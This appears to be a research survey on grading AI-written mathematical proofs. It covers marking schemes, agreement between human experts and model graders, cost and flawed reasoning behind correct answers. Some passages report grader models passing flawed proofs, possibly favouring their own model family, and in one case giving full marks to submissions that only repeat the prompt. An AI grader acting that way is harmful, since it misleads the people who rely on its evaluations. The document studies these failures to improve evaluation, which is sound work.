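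Ma and colleagues use the olympiad scale from 0 to 7 for their dataset, ProofBench. Five experts marked 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scale for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems, but gives experts a simpler guide with four levels: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong proof with some relevant results, and 0 for a worthless one. Experts may still give any whole number from 0 to 7.

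For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts to mark more than 1,300 proofs by five models, on 272 university mathematics problems from ten fields. Each proof is scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and passes if it scores at least 0.9. A score of 0.25 indicates a fundamental logical failure, and 0.9 indicates a fault only in the exposition.

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) uses only four marks. A complete proof gets 7, a proof with one or two minor local defects gets 6 or 5, and everything else gets 0.

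The table shows how the polynomial proof with the flawed last stage would probably fare under each system.

| System | Probable mark | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | incorrect | no |
| Ma and colleagues | 5 out of 7 | no cut-off |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | 0.75 out of 1 | no |
| Hasan and colleagues | 0 out of 7 | no |

Ma and colleagues can therefore give a 5 to a proof with a fatal gap, while Hasan and colleagues give a 5 only to a proof that is essentially right. Average marks from the two systems are not comparable.

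### Writing a marking scheme and allowing for other methods

Two of these teams used language models rather than have experts write every scheme by hand. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem and its reference solutions and asked for conditions that earn or lose points, along with a list of trivial work that earns none. They chose this model after experts rated schemes written by different models. The experts judged about 85% of the final schemes reasonable and of high quality. Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Pro draft the schemes and Gemini 3.0 Pro check them, and experts then revised them repeatedly until the schemes met the experts' own standards.

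A marking scheme based on one solution can penalise a proof that takes another route. Ma and colleagues therefore told their experts to use the scheme as a guide to the expected solution and to give proper credit for valid alternatives. Gonzalez and colleagues required their experts to give full marks to any logically complete proof.

A grader that uses an outline of the reference proof as a checklist can take marks off a complete proof that uses a different method. For example, a problem from a 2026 Romanian selection test asks whether a sequence of positive integers can exist in which every term from some point on equals the product of all earlier terms divided by their sum. No such sequence exists. The reference proof starts by dividing the running sum and the newest term by their greatest common divisor, but GPT-5.5 reached the divisibility result it needed by another calculation. Hasan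 and colleagues' automated grader gave GPT-5.5's proof 7 out of 7, while a separate check against an outline of the reference proof recorded the first step as absent.

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, group the reference solutions to each problem by approach and have a model write a separate grading scheme for each group. The grader matches each proof to one of these approaches and then applies the corresponding scheme. This helps with alternative approaches found in the reference solutions but does little for a proof whose method appears in none of them. Luong and colleagues report that their automated grader, which receives a reference solution and grading guidelines, is sometimes too harsh on correct proofs that use unconventional methods.

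### How far people agree

Human experts also disagree about proofs, and they disagree more when they have to choose an exact mark. The undergraduate figures in the table come from *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026). Students on the research team wrote 65 answers to first-year university exercises, some with deliberate mistakes. Two experts each marked half of the answers, and a third marked all of them, so every answer received two independent marks out of 5.

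| Source | Material marked twice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | about 10% of 5,062 proofs | same verdict on 90.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | 41% of 435 proofs | within one point out of 7 on 87.5% |
| Gohr and colleagues | all 65 answers | same mark out of 5 on 32.3%, within one point on 72.3% |

Dekoninck and colleagues traced most disagreements to errors that one judge had overlooked, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also saw a list of possible problems written by the model o4-mini, without a verdict. Reading the same list might make two judges agree more often. To check for this influence, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's own before and after the change, and found no significant difference in agreement.

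The undergraduate markers agreed much less, partly because they had to decide how many marks to deduct for each flaw. Gohr and colleagues cite an earlier study by Moore in which four professors marked six proofs, and disagreement about how serious a mistake was caused more variation in marks than overlooked errors did. The undergraduates' marking scheme also left more to judgement than a list of stages would, because it described each mark from 0 to 5 in general terms for all the questions. The first version had overlapping criteria for neighbouring marks, and the team went through three more before settling on one strength and one weakness for each mark. Ma and colleagues' experts had a scheme for each problem and practised together before they started.

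Human disagreement limits how well any automated grader can appear to do. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate how often a single judge is wrong by assuming that two judges make mistakes independently. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if *p* is each judge's error rate:

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This gives a *p* of about 5%, so a perfect grader would match a single judge on about 95% of proofs. Similarly, the two sets of undergraduate marks had a correlation of 0.49 (1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together). If both sets measured a true mark equally well, each would have a correlation with it of √0.49, or 0.70. A perfect grader would give the true mark, so its marks would also have a correlation of 0.70 with either set.

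A grader that agrees with a person as often as two people agree with each other is therefore still some way below the ceiling. The independence assumption is doubtful, however, because both readers are likely to miss a subtle error. In that case the human labels contain more mistakes than the estimated 5%, and a grader that missed the same errors would look better than it is.

### Agreement on one proof and on an average

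On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the human judges 89.3% of the time. By the reasoning above, this corresponds to an error rate of about 6%, close to the 5% estimated for a person. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-4.1 was right only 61.4% of the time, while a grader that rejected every proof would have been right 64% of the time, because only 36% of the proofs were correct. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on other human verdicts from the corpus, which raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%.

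Gohr and colleagues tested graders less directly. One model wrote feedback on an answer, and a second converted the feedback into a mark without seeing the answer. In the best configuration, these marks correlated with the final human marks at 0.57 to 0.64, depending on the second model. The correlation between the two human markers was slightly lower, at 0.49, but the final marks came from reviewing every disagreement, so they should be easier to match than one person's marks. The team had also developed its prompts on about half of the questions.

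Luong and colleagues found that automated grading agreed closely with experts on models' average marks, but much less closely on individual proofs. Their grader, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked 840 proofs by 14 models. Its average marks for each model had a correlation with the experts' averages of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. But when the researchers asked models to sort 1,000 individual proofs into four quality categories, the best model, o3, chose the experts' category only 54.0% of the time. The categories were about equally common, so guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time.

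Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose a grader's marks are typically off by 2 points, randomly in either direction. Over 30 proofs, most of these errors cancel, and the average is typically off by only 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. The 14 models' average marks on the advanced problems ranged from about 0.2 to 4.6 points out of 7, so an error of that size would rarely change their order by much. Consistent generosity also doesn't lower the correlation, so a grader that gave every proof one point more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

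The test on individual proofs was also harder because the models received no reference solution or grading guidelines. Luong and colleagues recommend using their grader to aid human verification, and they based all their main results on expert marks.

### What reference solutions and marking schemes add

Ma and colleagues measured how much this material helps by giving the same graders different amounts of it. The table shows the average absolute difference from the experts' marks on the 0 to 7 scale, and the bias, which is positive if the grader is too generous.

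| Material given | o3: average error | o3: bias | DeepSeek-R1: average error | DeepSeek-R1: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.84 | +2.58 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 2.74 | +2.45 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.30 | +0.42 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.36 | +0.73 |

The marking scheme contributed most of the improvement. Without either document, o3 scored poor proofs (0 to 2 points from the experts) an average of 1.7 points too high. It scored good proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points lower than when it had both documents. Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader without this material cannot tell how close a proof is to a solution. A weak proof of the polynomial problem, for example, could contain a page of true statements about roots without reaching the second stage.

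Part of the benefit comes from using the same scheme as the experts. When the researchers gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the same problem, its marks moved further from the experts', even though the experts had not followed their own scheme rigidly. Seven points can often be divided in more than one reasonable way, so some of the error without a scheme probably comes from weighting partial work differently.

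This may also explain why Dekoninck and colleagues found so little benefit from reference solutions. Their graders only had to decide whether a proof was correct, not measure partial progress. With a reference solution, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3's rose from 83.1% to 85.9%. The researchers describe the gains as small and not significant.

Gonzalez and colleagues compared two kinds of marking scheme. The first applied an expert's standard, which lets a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The second applied the standard of a particular course and penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' marks at 0.69 under the first scheme and 0.67 under the second. The researchers conclude that the wording of a scheme has little effect and that a model's marks depend largely on its own standard of rigour.

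That conclusion applies only to a change from one detailed scheme to another, so it doesn't conflict with the large gains Ma and colleagues found from having a scheme at all. The comparison also could not show that a stricter scheme improves agreement, since the experts had marked by the first standard. The marks themselves are better evidence, and they hardly fell under the course scheme. For example, the average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs went from 0.957 to 0.926. The graders may have been ignoring the extra restrictions, although a small drop would also be right if few proofs broke them.

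### Choosing the best of several proofs

A scale finer than correct or incorrect helps a grader choose among several attempts. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. Always choosing the best proof would have given an average of 4.62 points. The team's grader, which combines five readings by o3 with a reference solution and marking scheme, chose proofs averaging 4.14. An o3 grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect chose proofs averaging 2.48, because it could not rank proofs with the same label.

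The two teams disagree about whether to mark proofs separately or compare them in pairs. In Ma and colleagues' test, separate marks worked better than two kinds of tournament. In Dekoninck and colleagues' test on 60 problems, where o4-mini both wrote and graded the proofs, tournaments chose a correct proof about 10 percentage points more often than separate marks or verdicts did. The marking scheme may explain the difference. A grader with a scheme can place each proof on a fixed scale, while a grader without one may find it easier to recognise the better of two proofs than to decide what mark either deserves.

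### Lenient and strict graders

The experts in Gonzalez and colleagues' study passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven models then marked the same proofs, and several gave much higher marks. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. In combinatorics, its marks averaged 0.36 higher than the experts' on a scale with a maximum of 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 higher.

The table gives results for three of the graders. The balanced F1 scores were calculated for this report from the published rates, as were the shares of sound proofs that the first and last graders accepted.

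| Grader | Proofs passed | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 91% | 62.0% | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 88% | 60.4% | 72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 98% | 25.2% | 40 |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. Out of 100 proofs, it wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8. A pass rate close to the experts' is therefore weak evidence that a grader is accurate.

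The direction of error also varied by field. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave marks 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that experts accept unstated steps in standard calculations with contour integrals, while the models required every step. In combinatorics, the generous graders seem to have rewarded proofs that only looked rigorous. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick also gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

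Hasan and colleagues audited a newer grader in 2026 and found the opposite tendency. They used 35 problems from twelve olympiads and selection tests held that year and 22 from IMO-ProofBench. They left out geometry because models can turn it into algebra too long for people to check. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the models' proofs with access to a reference proof, and a panel of IMO medallists then marked 50 of the proofs without seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's marks.

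The panel and the grader agreed on whether the proof passed in 48 of the 50 cases. They gave the same mark in 30 cases, and the grader's mark was lower in the other 20. Most of these differences were small, such as a 6 from the grader and a 7 from the panel. In the two cases where they disagreed about passing, the grader gave both proofs a 0, while the panel gave one a 5 and the other a 7.

The panel also passed all 36 proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol passed. In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, experts found flaws in about 17% of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed. A better model could explain the improvement, but so could other differences between the studies. Hasan and colleagues' rules give 0 to any proof with a gap in an essential step, which encourages strictness, and olympiad problems may be easier to judge than graduate mathematics.

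The audit is also small. None of the 36 passes was a false acceptance, but the true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as about 8%. The researchers chose the proofs to include similar numbers at each of the grader's marks, so 96% is not its expected accuracy on an ordinary set. The panel's members read separate sets of proofs, so the audit can't show how often they would have agreed with one another. Some of the 20 lower marks may be right, as GPT-5's objections often were in Huang and colleagues' review.

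The result should not be assumed to hold for research mathematics, where GPT-5.5 missed at least a third of the known errors on a single reading in Barkallah and colleagues' test.

Instructions can also make a grader more generous or more severe. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six recent model configurations mark about 28 student scripts from a discrete mathematics exam. The first prompt demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, and the models sometimes took off too many points. A second prompt, which told them to credit valid ideas even if the presentation was imperfect, brought the average mark per question closer to the human mark for all six.

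But the second prompt did not always make the marks better at separating strong students from weak ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total fell from 12.66 to 8.00 points, but the correlation between its totals and the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. Ma and colleagues found that the best instruction also depends on the model. Telling graders to follow the marking scheme literally made Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate by making it less generous, but it made o3, which already had almost no bias, too harsh.

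### Proofs by the grader's own model family

A model might favour proofs written by itself or by another model in its family. Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with a regression that controlled for each proof's human-judged quality and each grader's general strictness. The effect of a shared family ranged from −0.014 to +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the largest value would be less than a quarter of a point out of 7.

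Other results seem to show a larger effect. In Dekoninck and colleagues' study, three of four models were least accurate when grading their own proofs. o3 graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and at least 84.8% of each other model's. Ma and colleagues found that, on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high, DeepSeek-R1's 0.45 points too high, and o3's slightly too low.

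However, lower accuracy does not imply favouritism. In Ma and colleagues' test, o3 marked its own proofs 0.37 points too low and was most generous to Gemini's, which DeepSeek-R1 overmarked almost as much as its own. Every grader apparently found Gemini's flawed proofs persuasive, which would explain part of Gemini's apparent self-preference. The regression is the better guide to favouritism because it separates the effect of a proof's author from the effect of its quality, although it covers only the models in that study.

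### Repeated readings and mixed graders

A single reading by one model can be unreliable, even with a good marking scheme. Mahdavi and colleagues compared several graders' marks with human marks on 90 proofs.

| Grader | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| Nemotron, one reading | 0.563 |
| Nemotron, average of five readings | 0.726 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one reading | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one reading | 0.766 |
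| Equal-weighted average of all three models | 0.803 |

Nemotron is a fairly small open model from Nvidia, and averaging five of its readings made it almost as good as one reading by Gemini 2.5 Pro. More readings would have brought smaller gains. If all readings are equally accurate and any two have a correlation of ρ with each other, the correlation between the average of *k* readings and the human marks is:

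*r*ₖ = *r*₁ × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ))

The two Nemotron figures imply a ρ of about 0.5. As *k* grows, *r*ₖ approaches 0.563/√0.5, or about 0.80, so even unlimited readings by Nemotron would do only about as well as the combination of three models. Repetition removes the random part of a grader's error but not the mistakes it makes every time, which a different model may not share.

Combining several verdicts also helps less when the grader is already good. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised GPT-5's accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus from 89.3% to 90.8%. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the median of five o3 marks was within one point of the experts' mark on 77.7% of proofs, compared with 75.5% for a typical single mark. Asking o3 to criticise its own assessment before giving a final mark did not consistently improve its grading.

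A comparison between two models would be unfair if a different grader marked each model's proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave marks 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same proofs with the same marking schemes. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore used all three graders for every proof in their main experiment, which covered olympiad problems from 2024 to 2026.

Repeated grading did not correct one error in that experiment. Some submissions contained no mathematics, only the prompt copied over and over for tens of thousands of characters. In the reported cases, Nemotron gave these submissions 7 out of 7 on all five readings, and one of its explanations described a perfect solution. Even when both Gemini models gave 0, the average was above 2, higher than most genuine attempts received.

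The researchers added a rule for such cases. If Nemotron's mark is the highest and the three marks differ by at least four points, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's mark counts. The rule applied to 53 of 7,199 submissions. It lowered the correlation on the 90 human-marked proofs from 0.802 to 0.770, but none of those proofs was empty, so the researchers could not use them to detect the fault or measure the rule's benefit.

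## What step and proof grading costs

Carefully checking every step of one olympiad solution can take a person two and a half hours. A language model can grade a similar solution as pass or fail for less than a cent.

### Expert hours

Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours to label 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, an average of about 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. Each solution went through one round of annotation, which took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review, which took another 63 minutes, or about 40% of the total. The longest solutions took up to 4 hours. Much of the time probably goes into understanding the whole argument, so dividing the same proof into half as many steps would not halve the grading time.

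Marking a whole proof is quicker. Gonzalez and colleagues report that grading five models' proofs of 272 problems took more than 1,000 hours, or about 44 minutes for each of the 1,360 proofs. Two experts marked each problem whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements. If every proof had exactly two readings, each reading took about 22 minutes.

Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges label 5,062 proofs for the Open Proof Corpus in four weeks. About 10% of the proofs were read twice, which makes roughly 5,570 gradings. If every judge had worked 40 hours a week, the total would be 2,080 hours, which gives a rough upper limit of 22 minutes per grading on average. The judges also reported that model-written lists of possible problems made them significantly more efficient.

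The table converts these times into money at an assumed $60 an hour, chosen because it equals $1 a minute.

| Project | What the experts produced | Minutes per solution | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | A label for every step, reviewed three times | 153 | $153 ($16 per step) |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | A score, a justification and marked errors, usually from two experts | 44 | $44 |
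| Dekoninck and colleagues | A verdict and a short justification, usually from one judge | at most 25 | at most $25 |

The projects also used different problems and models, so the step labels may not explain the whole gap. Pay may not be the only obstacle. First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, paid its graders, but Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helps run it, told Scientific American that grading such solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

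### Computation for continuation estimates

Continuation estimates replace expert time with computation. Suppose a solution has ten steps of 100 tokens each, and a model writes 8 endings after each of the first nine steps. An ending that starts after step 1 has nine steps left to write, one that starts after step 2 has eight, and so on. The total is:

8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) × 100 = 36,000 tokens

This is 36 times the length of the solution. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, it costs 3.6 cents, or about 0.4 cents per step, compared with $16 for a human label. Binary search uses fewer tokens. If the first error is in step 7 and every test gives the right result, the search tests steps 5, 7 and 6, and the model writes 8 × (5 + 3 + 4) × 100 = 9,600 tokens.

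Costs rise quickly for longer solutions. With twenty steps of the same size, testing every step takes 152,000 tokens, about four times as many as in the ten-step example, because there are twice as many starting points and the endings are longer. If a reasoning model wrote a 10,000-token trace for each of the 72 endings in the ten-step example, the total would be 720,000 tokens, or 72 cents. The method also needs a final answer to check, so it can't grade most proofs.

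### Cheap and expensive judges

A model that reads the proof and gives a verdict avoids this problem, but prices vary widely. On Dekoninck and colleagues' 292 test proofs, GPT-5 cost $117.77, or 40 cents per proof, and Qwen3-235B cost $3.79, or 1.3 cents per proof. If these totals cover the five readings used for majority votes, one reading costs a fifth as much. GPT-5 was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than Qwen3-235B, but price was a poor guide to accuracy overall. GPT-4.1 cost five times as much as Qwen3-235B and was far less accurate.

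In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) compared cheap and expensive judges on IMO-GradingBench, the same 1,000 expert-marked proofs that Luong and colleagues had asked models to sort into four categories. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and the proof, but no marking scheme for the problem. It had to give a mark of 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

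Grayzel used one random sample of 200 proofs to choose three cheap open-weight models, and a separate sample of 200 to compare them with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the results on the second sample.

| Judge | Same verdict as the experts | Cohen's kappa | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.716 | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.664 | $0.0035 |
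| Majority of the three cheap judges | 85.5% | 0.673 | $0.0087 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.680 | $0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.655 | $0.035 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.568 | $0.0036 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

Failing every proof, as in the last row, scores high because the experts failed 143 of the 200 proofs, or 71.5%. It still makes 57 mistakes, compared with 29 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 25 for GPT-OSS-120B. On all 1,000 proofs, it scores 65.9%, because the experts passed a larger share.

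GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.7, and the three cheap judges together cost a quarter as much as Gemini at its default setting. Grayzel tested whether the cheap judges were more than 5 percentage points worse than the expensive models, and ruled this out for GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the majority vote. The results don't show that the cheap judges are better, and Gemma-4-31B was measurably worse than both expensive models.

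The ranking of the top models is uncertain. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% was the best of four runs that averaged 85.1%, although using the average does not change the main conclusion. On the full 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat GPT-OSS-120B, 87.3% to 84.2%. Grayzel ran the expensive models only once, and only on the 200 proofs.

More reasoning helped only some judges. At its high setting, Gemini used about 10,400 reasoning tokens per proof instead of 2,400 and cost four times as much, but its agreement with the experts stayed at 84.0%. On the first sample, GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting.

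The reference solution may explain why cheap judges are competitive. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested judges without one and found smaller models up to about 10% behind the leading ones in balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on sound and flawed proofs). A set of prompts aimed at the smaller models' typical mistakes brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dekoninck and colleagues' results also weakly support this explanation. A reference solution raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B by 3.1 points and that of an 8-billion-parameter model by 4.7, but did not help GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

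Even expensive checking makes mistakes on research problems. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes a proof and another criticises it until a fresh critic accepts it. On First Proof, writing and checking together cost about $350 per problem, compared with about $12 for a single query to GPT-5.5-Pro. The critic accepted one proof that the referees rejected, and it kept rejecting another that the referees judged correct apart from minor revisions.

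### Majority and unanimous votes

Three judges can pass a proof by majority vote or by unanimous vote. Grayzel calculates precision and recall for passes instead of rejections. Precision is the share of proofs passed by the judges that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of proofs passed by the experts that the judges also passed. The table covers all 1,000 proofs, of which the experts passed 341. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

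| Rule | Proofs passed | Precision | Recall | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 418 | 0.744 | 0.912 | 107 | 30 |
| Unanimous | 310 | 0.855 | 0.777 | 45 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 340 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 63 | 64 |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority prevents 62 false acceptances but fails 46 more sound proofs. That is worthwhile for someone collecting proofs that others will rely on, but less suitable for a benchmark score, where both rules give the wrong pass rate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gives an almost exactly correct pass rate because it wrongly accepts about as many proofs as it wrongly rejects.

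Grayzel predicted that unanimity would agree with the experts most often on the 600 proofs not used in either sample, but both rules scored 87.3%. The difference in precision did reappear, at 0.861 for unanimity and 0.776 for the majority. It also appeared on the 435 proofs in ProofBench, the dataset of Ma and colleagues, which all three judges marked for $2.74 in total. But unanimity failed 41% of the sound proofs in ProofBench, mainly because DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much stricter than before. It had been the best of the three judges and Gemma-4-31B the worst, but on ProofBench their ranks were reversed, so a team that relied on one cheap judge could easily choose the wrong one.

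Some of the false acceptances come from the marking scale. The experts gave a 4 or 5 to 32 of the 45 flawed proofs that passed unanimously. The judges could not give those marks and had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 is a pass. GPT-5.5 marked 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks, and it agreed with the experts on 22 and with the cheap judges on 18. This suggests that many of the disputes were probably close calls.

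### A design for grading 1,000 proofs

Graders can also use cheap judges to identify which proofs need an expert. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar process for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Three leading models marked each solution, and if their marks were within one point, the team used the lowest. People then reviewed every solution, using the models' explanations to work faster. Small problems in the wording of the marking schemes were a major source of disagreement between people and models, so experts have to spend some time preparing the schemes.

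Reviewing every proof is expensive, and most reviews only confirm what the judges agreed on. Grayzel's published rates for single judges, pairs and the full trio are enough to calculate how often the judges agreed and how often they were wrong when they agreed.

| Cheap judges' verdicts | Proofs | Sound according to the experts | Flawed according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 310 | 265 | 45 |
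| Split | 233 | 64 | 169 |
| All fail | 457 | 12 | 445 |

A reasonable design would therefore have experts read all 233 split cases, plus random samples of 100 unanimous passes and 50 unanimous fails. The sample of passes is larger because about 15% of them are wrong, compared with 3% of the fails. The cost estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The judges perform as they did on IMO-GradingBench, with a reference solution for every problem.
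- An expert verdict takes 44 minutes, as in Gonzalez and colleagues' study, and costs $60 an hour.
- The experts' verdicts are correct.
- Reference solutions and grading instructions already exist.

| Work | Proofs | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cheap judges | 1,000 | 0 | $9 |
| Experts on split verdicts | 233 | 171 | $10,250 |
| Experts on sampled passes | 100 | 73 | $4,400 |
| Experts on sampled fails | 50 | 37 | $2,200 |
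| Total | 383 read by experts | 281 | about $16,900 |

Expert grading of all 1,000 proofs would take 733 hours and cost $44,000. If the experts labelled every step at Pandit and colleagues' rate, the same design would cost about $58,600 instead of $153,000. The real saving may be smaller, because split cases are probably harder than average and take longer to read.

If experts settled only the split cases and skipped the random samples, the design would report 310 + 64 = 374 sound proofs, or 37.4%, when the true figure is 34.1%. Grading the samples lets experts estimate how many unanimous verdicts are wrong, which removes this bias on average and leaves a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. About 40 of the 1,000 proofs would still be labeled incorrectly, because the samples correct the overall score but not each proof's label. Experts could use the judges' objections to work faster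 on the split cases, but they should read the sampled proofs without seeing the objections, so that the audit stays independent.

The design also works on ProofBench, although the judges rank in a different order there. The same calculation gives split verdicts on 78 of the 435 proofs (18%) and unanimous but wrong verdicts on only 15 (3%).

The judges' fees hardly affect the total. Having Claude Opus 4.7 mark all 1,000 proofs as well would add $162, which is less than the cost of three hours of expert time. The experts would only have to grade four fewer proofs to cover it. Grayzel's price difference matters more when a judge runs constantly, as in training. A million verdicts would cost about $1,600 with GPT-OSS-120B and $162,000 with Claude Opus 4.7.

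## How often correct final answers rest on flawed steps

Researchers have found errors in about 3% to 53% of solutions with correct final answers. The rate depends on the difficulty of the problems, the model, how the researchers chose the solutions, and what the graders counted as an error.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer reached through flawed steps. A problem defines a round of three moves: reflect a point in the *x*-axis, shift it up by 2, and reflect it in the *y*-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. A small Qwen model worked backwards but treated each move as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still right because any two rounds return a point to its starting position. The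 solution never mentions this, and the same method would fail for most other sets of moves.

### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues measured how often correct answers rested on flawed steps for ten versions of a system built on one 70-billion-parameter model. For each version, two annotators checked solutions to 200 GSM8K problems, all with correct final answers. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept one, either by picking at random from those with the most common answer or by using an ORM or PRM to choose. The table shows six of the ten versions. The low end of each range counts solutions that both annotators rejected, and the high end counts those that at least one rejected.

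| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Flawed correct answers | Range | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with correct answers | majority vote | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% | 23.5% |
| Its own solutions with correct answers | ORM | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% | 16.6% |
| Human-written solutions | majority vote | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% | 22.3% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% | 14.8% |
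| Human-written solutions | PRM | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% | 14.1% |
| Human-written solutions, then its own solutions that an ORM rated highly | ORM | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% | 12.7% |

How the researchers chose the solution mattered at least as much as how they trained the model. The third, fourth and fifth rows describe the same trained model, but its rate falls from 11.4% to 3.5% when a PRM picks the solution. Users who take the model's first attempt don't get this reduction.

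The table is weaker evidence that training on final answers causes flawed reasoning, because the ranges in the first and third rows overlap. Further training on final answers hardly changed the rate for the model trained on human-written solutions, which went from 11.4% to 12.1%.

### Harder problems

On harder math problems, wrong steps often lead to the right answer, although Uesato and colleagues expected this to be rare in mathematics. The table shows what human experts found in the solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models that Zheng and colleagues used to build ProcessBench.

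| Source of problems | Correct final answers | With a flawed step | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The rate was higher on harder problems for every model they compared. A calculation by Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, helps explain why. Let α be the probability that a model reasons soundly, and ε the probability that unsound reasoning happens to reach the right answer. If sound reasoning always succeeds, the model is right with probability α + ε(1 − α), so:

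flawed share of correct answers = ε(1 − α) / (α + ε(1 − α))

The table applies this formula to 100 attempts with ε fixed at 10%.

| α | Sound correct answers | Flawed correct answers | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 1 | 1% |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

As problems get harder, the share of correct final answers that rest on flawed steps rises from 1% to 47%, even though flawed reasoning is no more likely to reach a correct answer. Models produce fewer sound solutions to hard problems, so flawed solutions make up more of those with correct answers.

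By the same reasoning, a stronger model should have a smaller share of correct answers that rest on flawed steps, given the same problems. Zheng and colleagues saw no model with a notably higher share than the others, but this is weak evidence against the prediction. Eight models supplied the 500 correct answers for each olympiad-level set, about 60 each, so only a large difference would have been visible.

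Ye and colleagues had Claude judge 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the responses with correct final answers. In one example, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has a different weight. The task is to find the fewest weighings that will identify it. The model began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The two sides would not balance even if all the coins were genuine, so the model's deductions from the result were worthless. It still gave the correct answer, 2.

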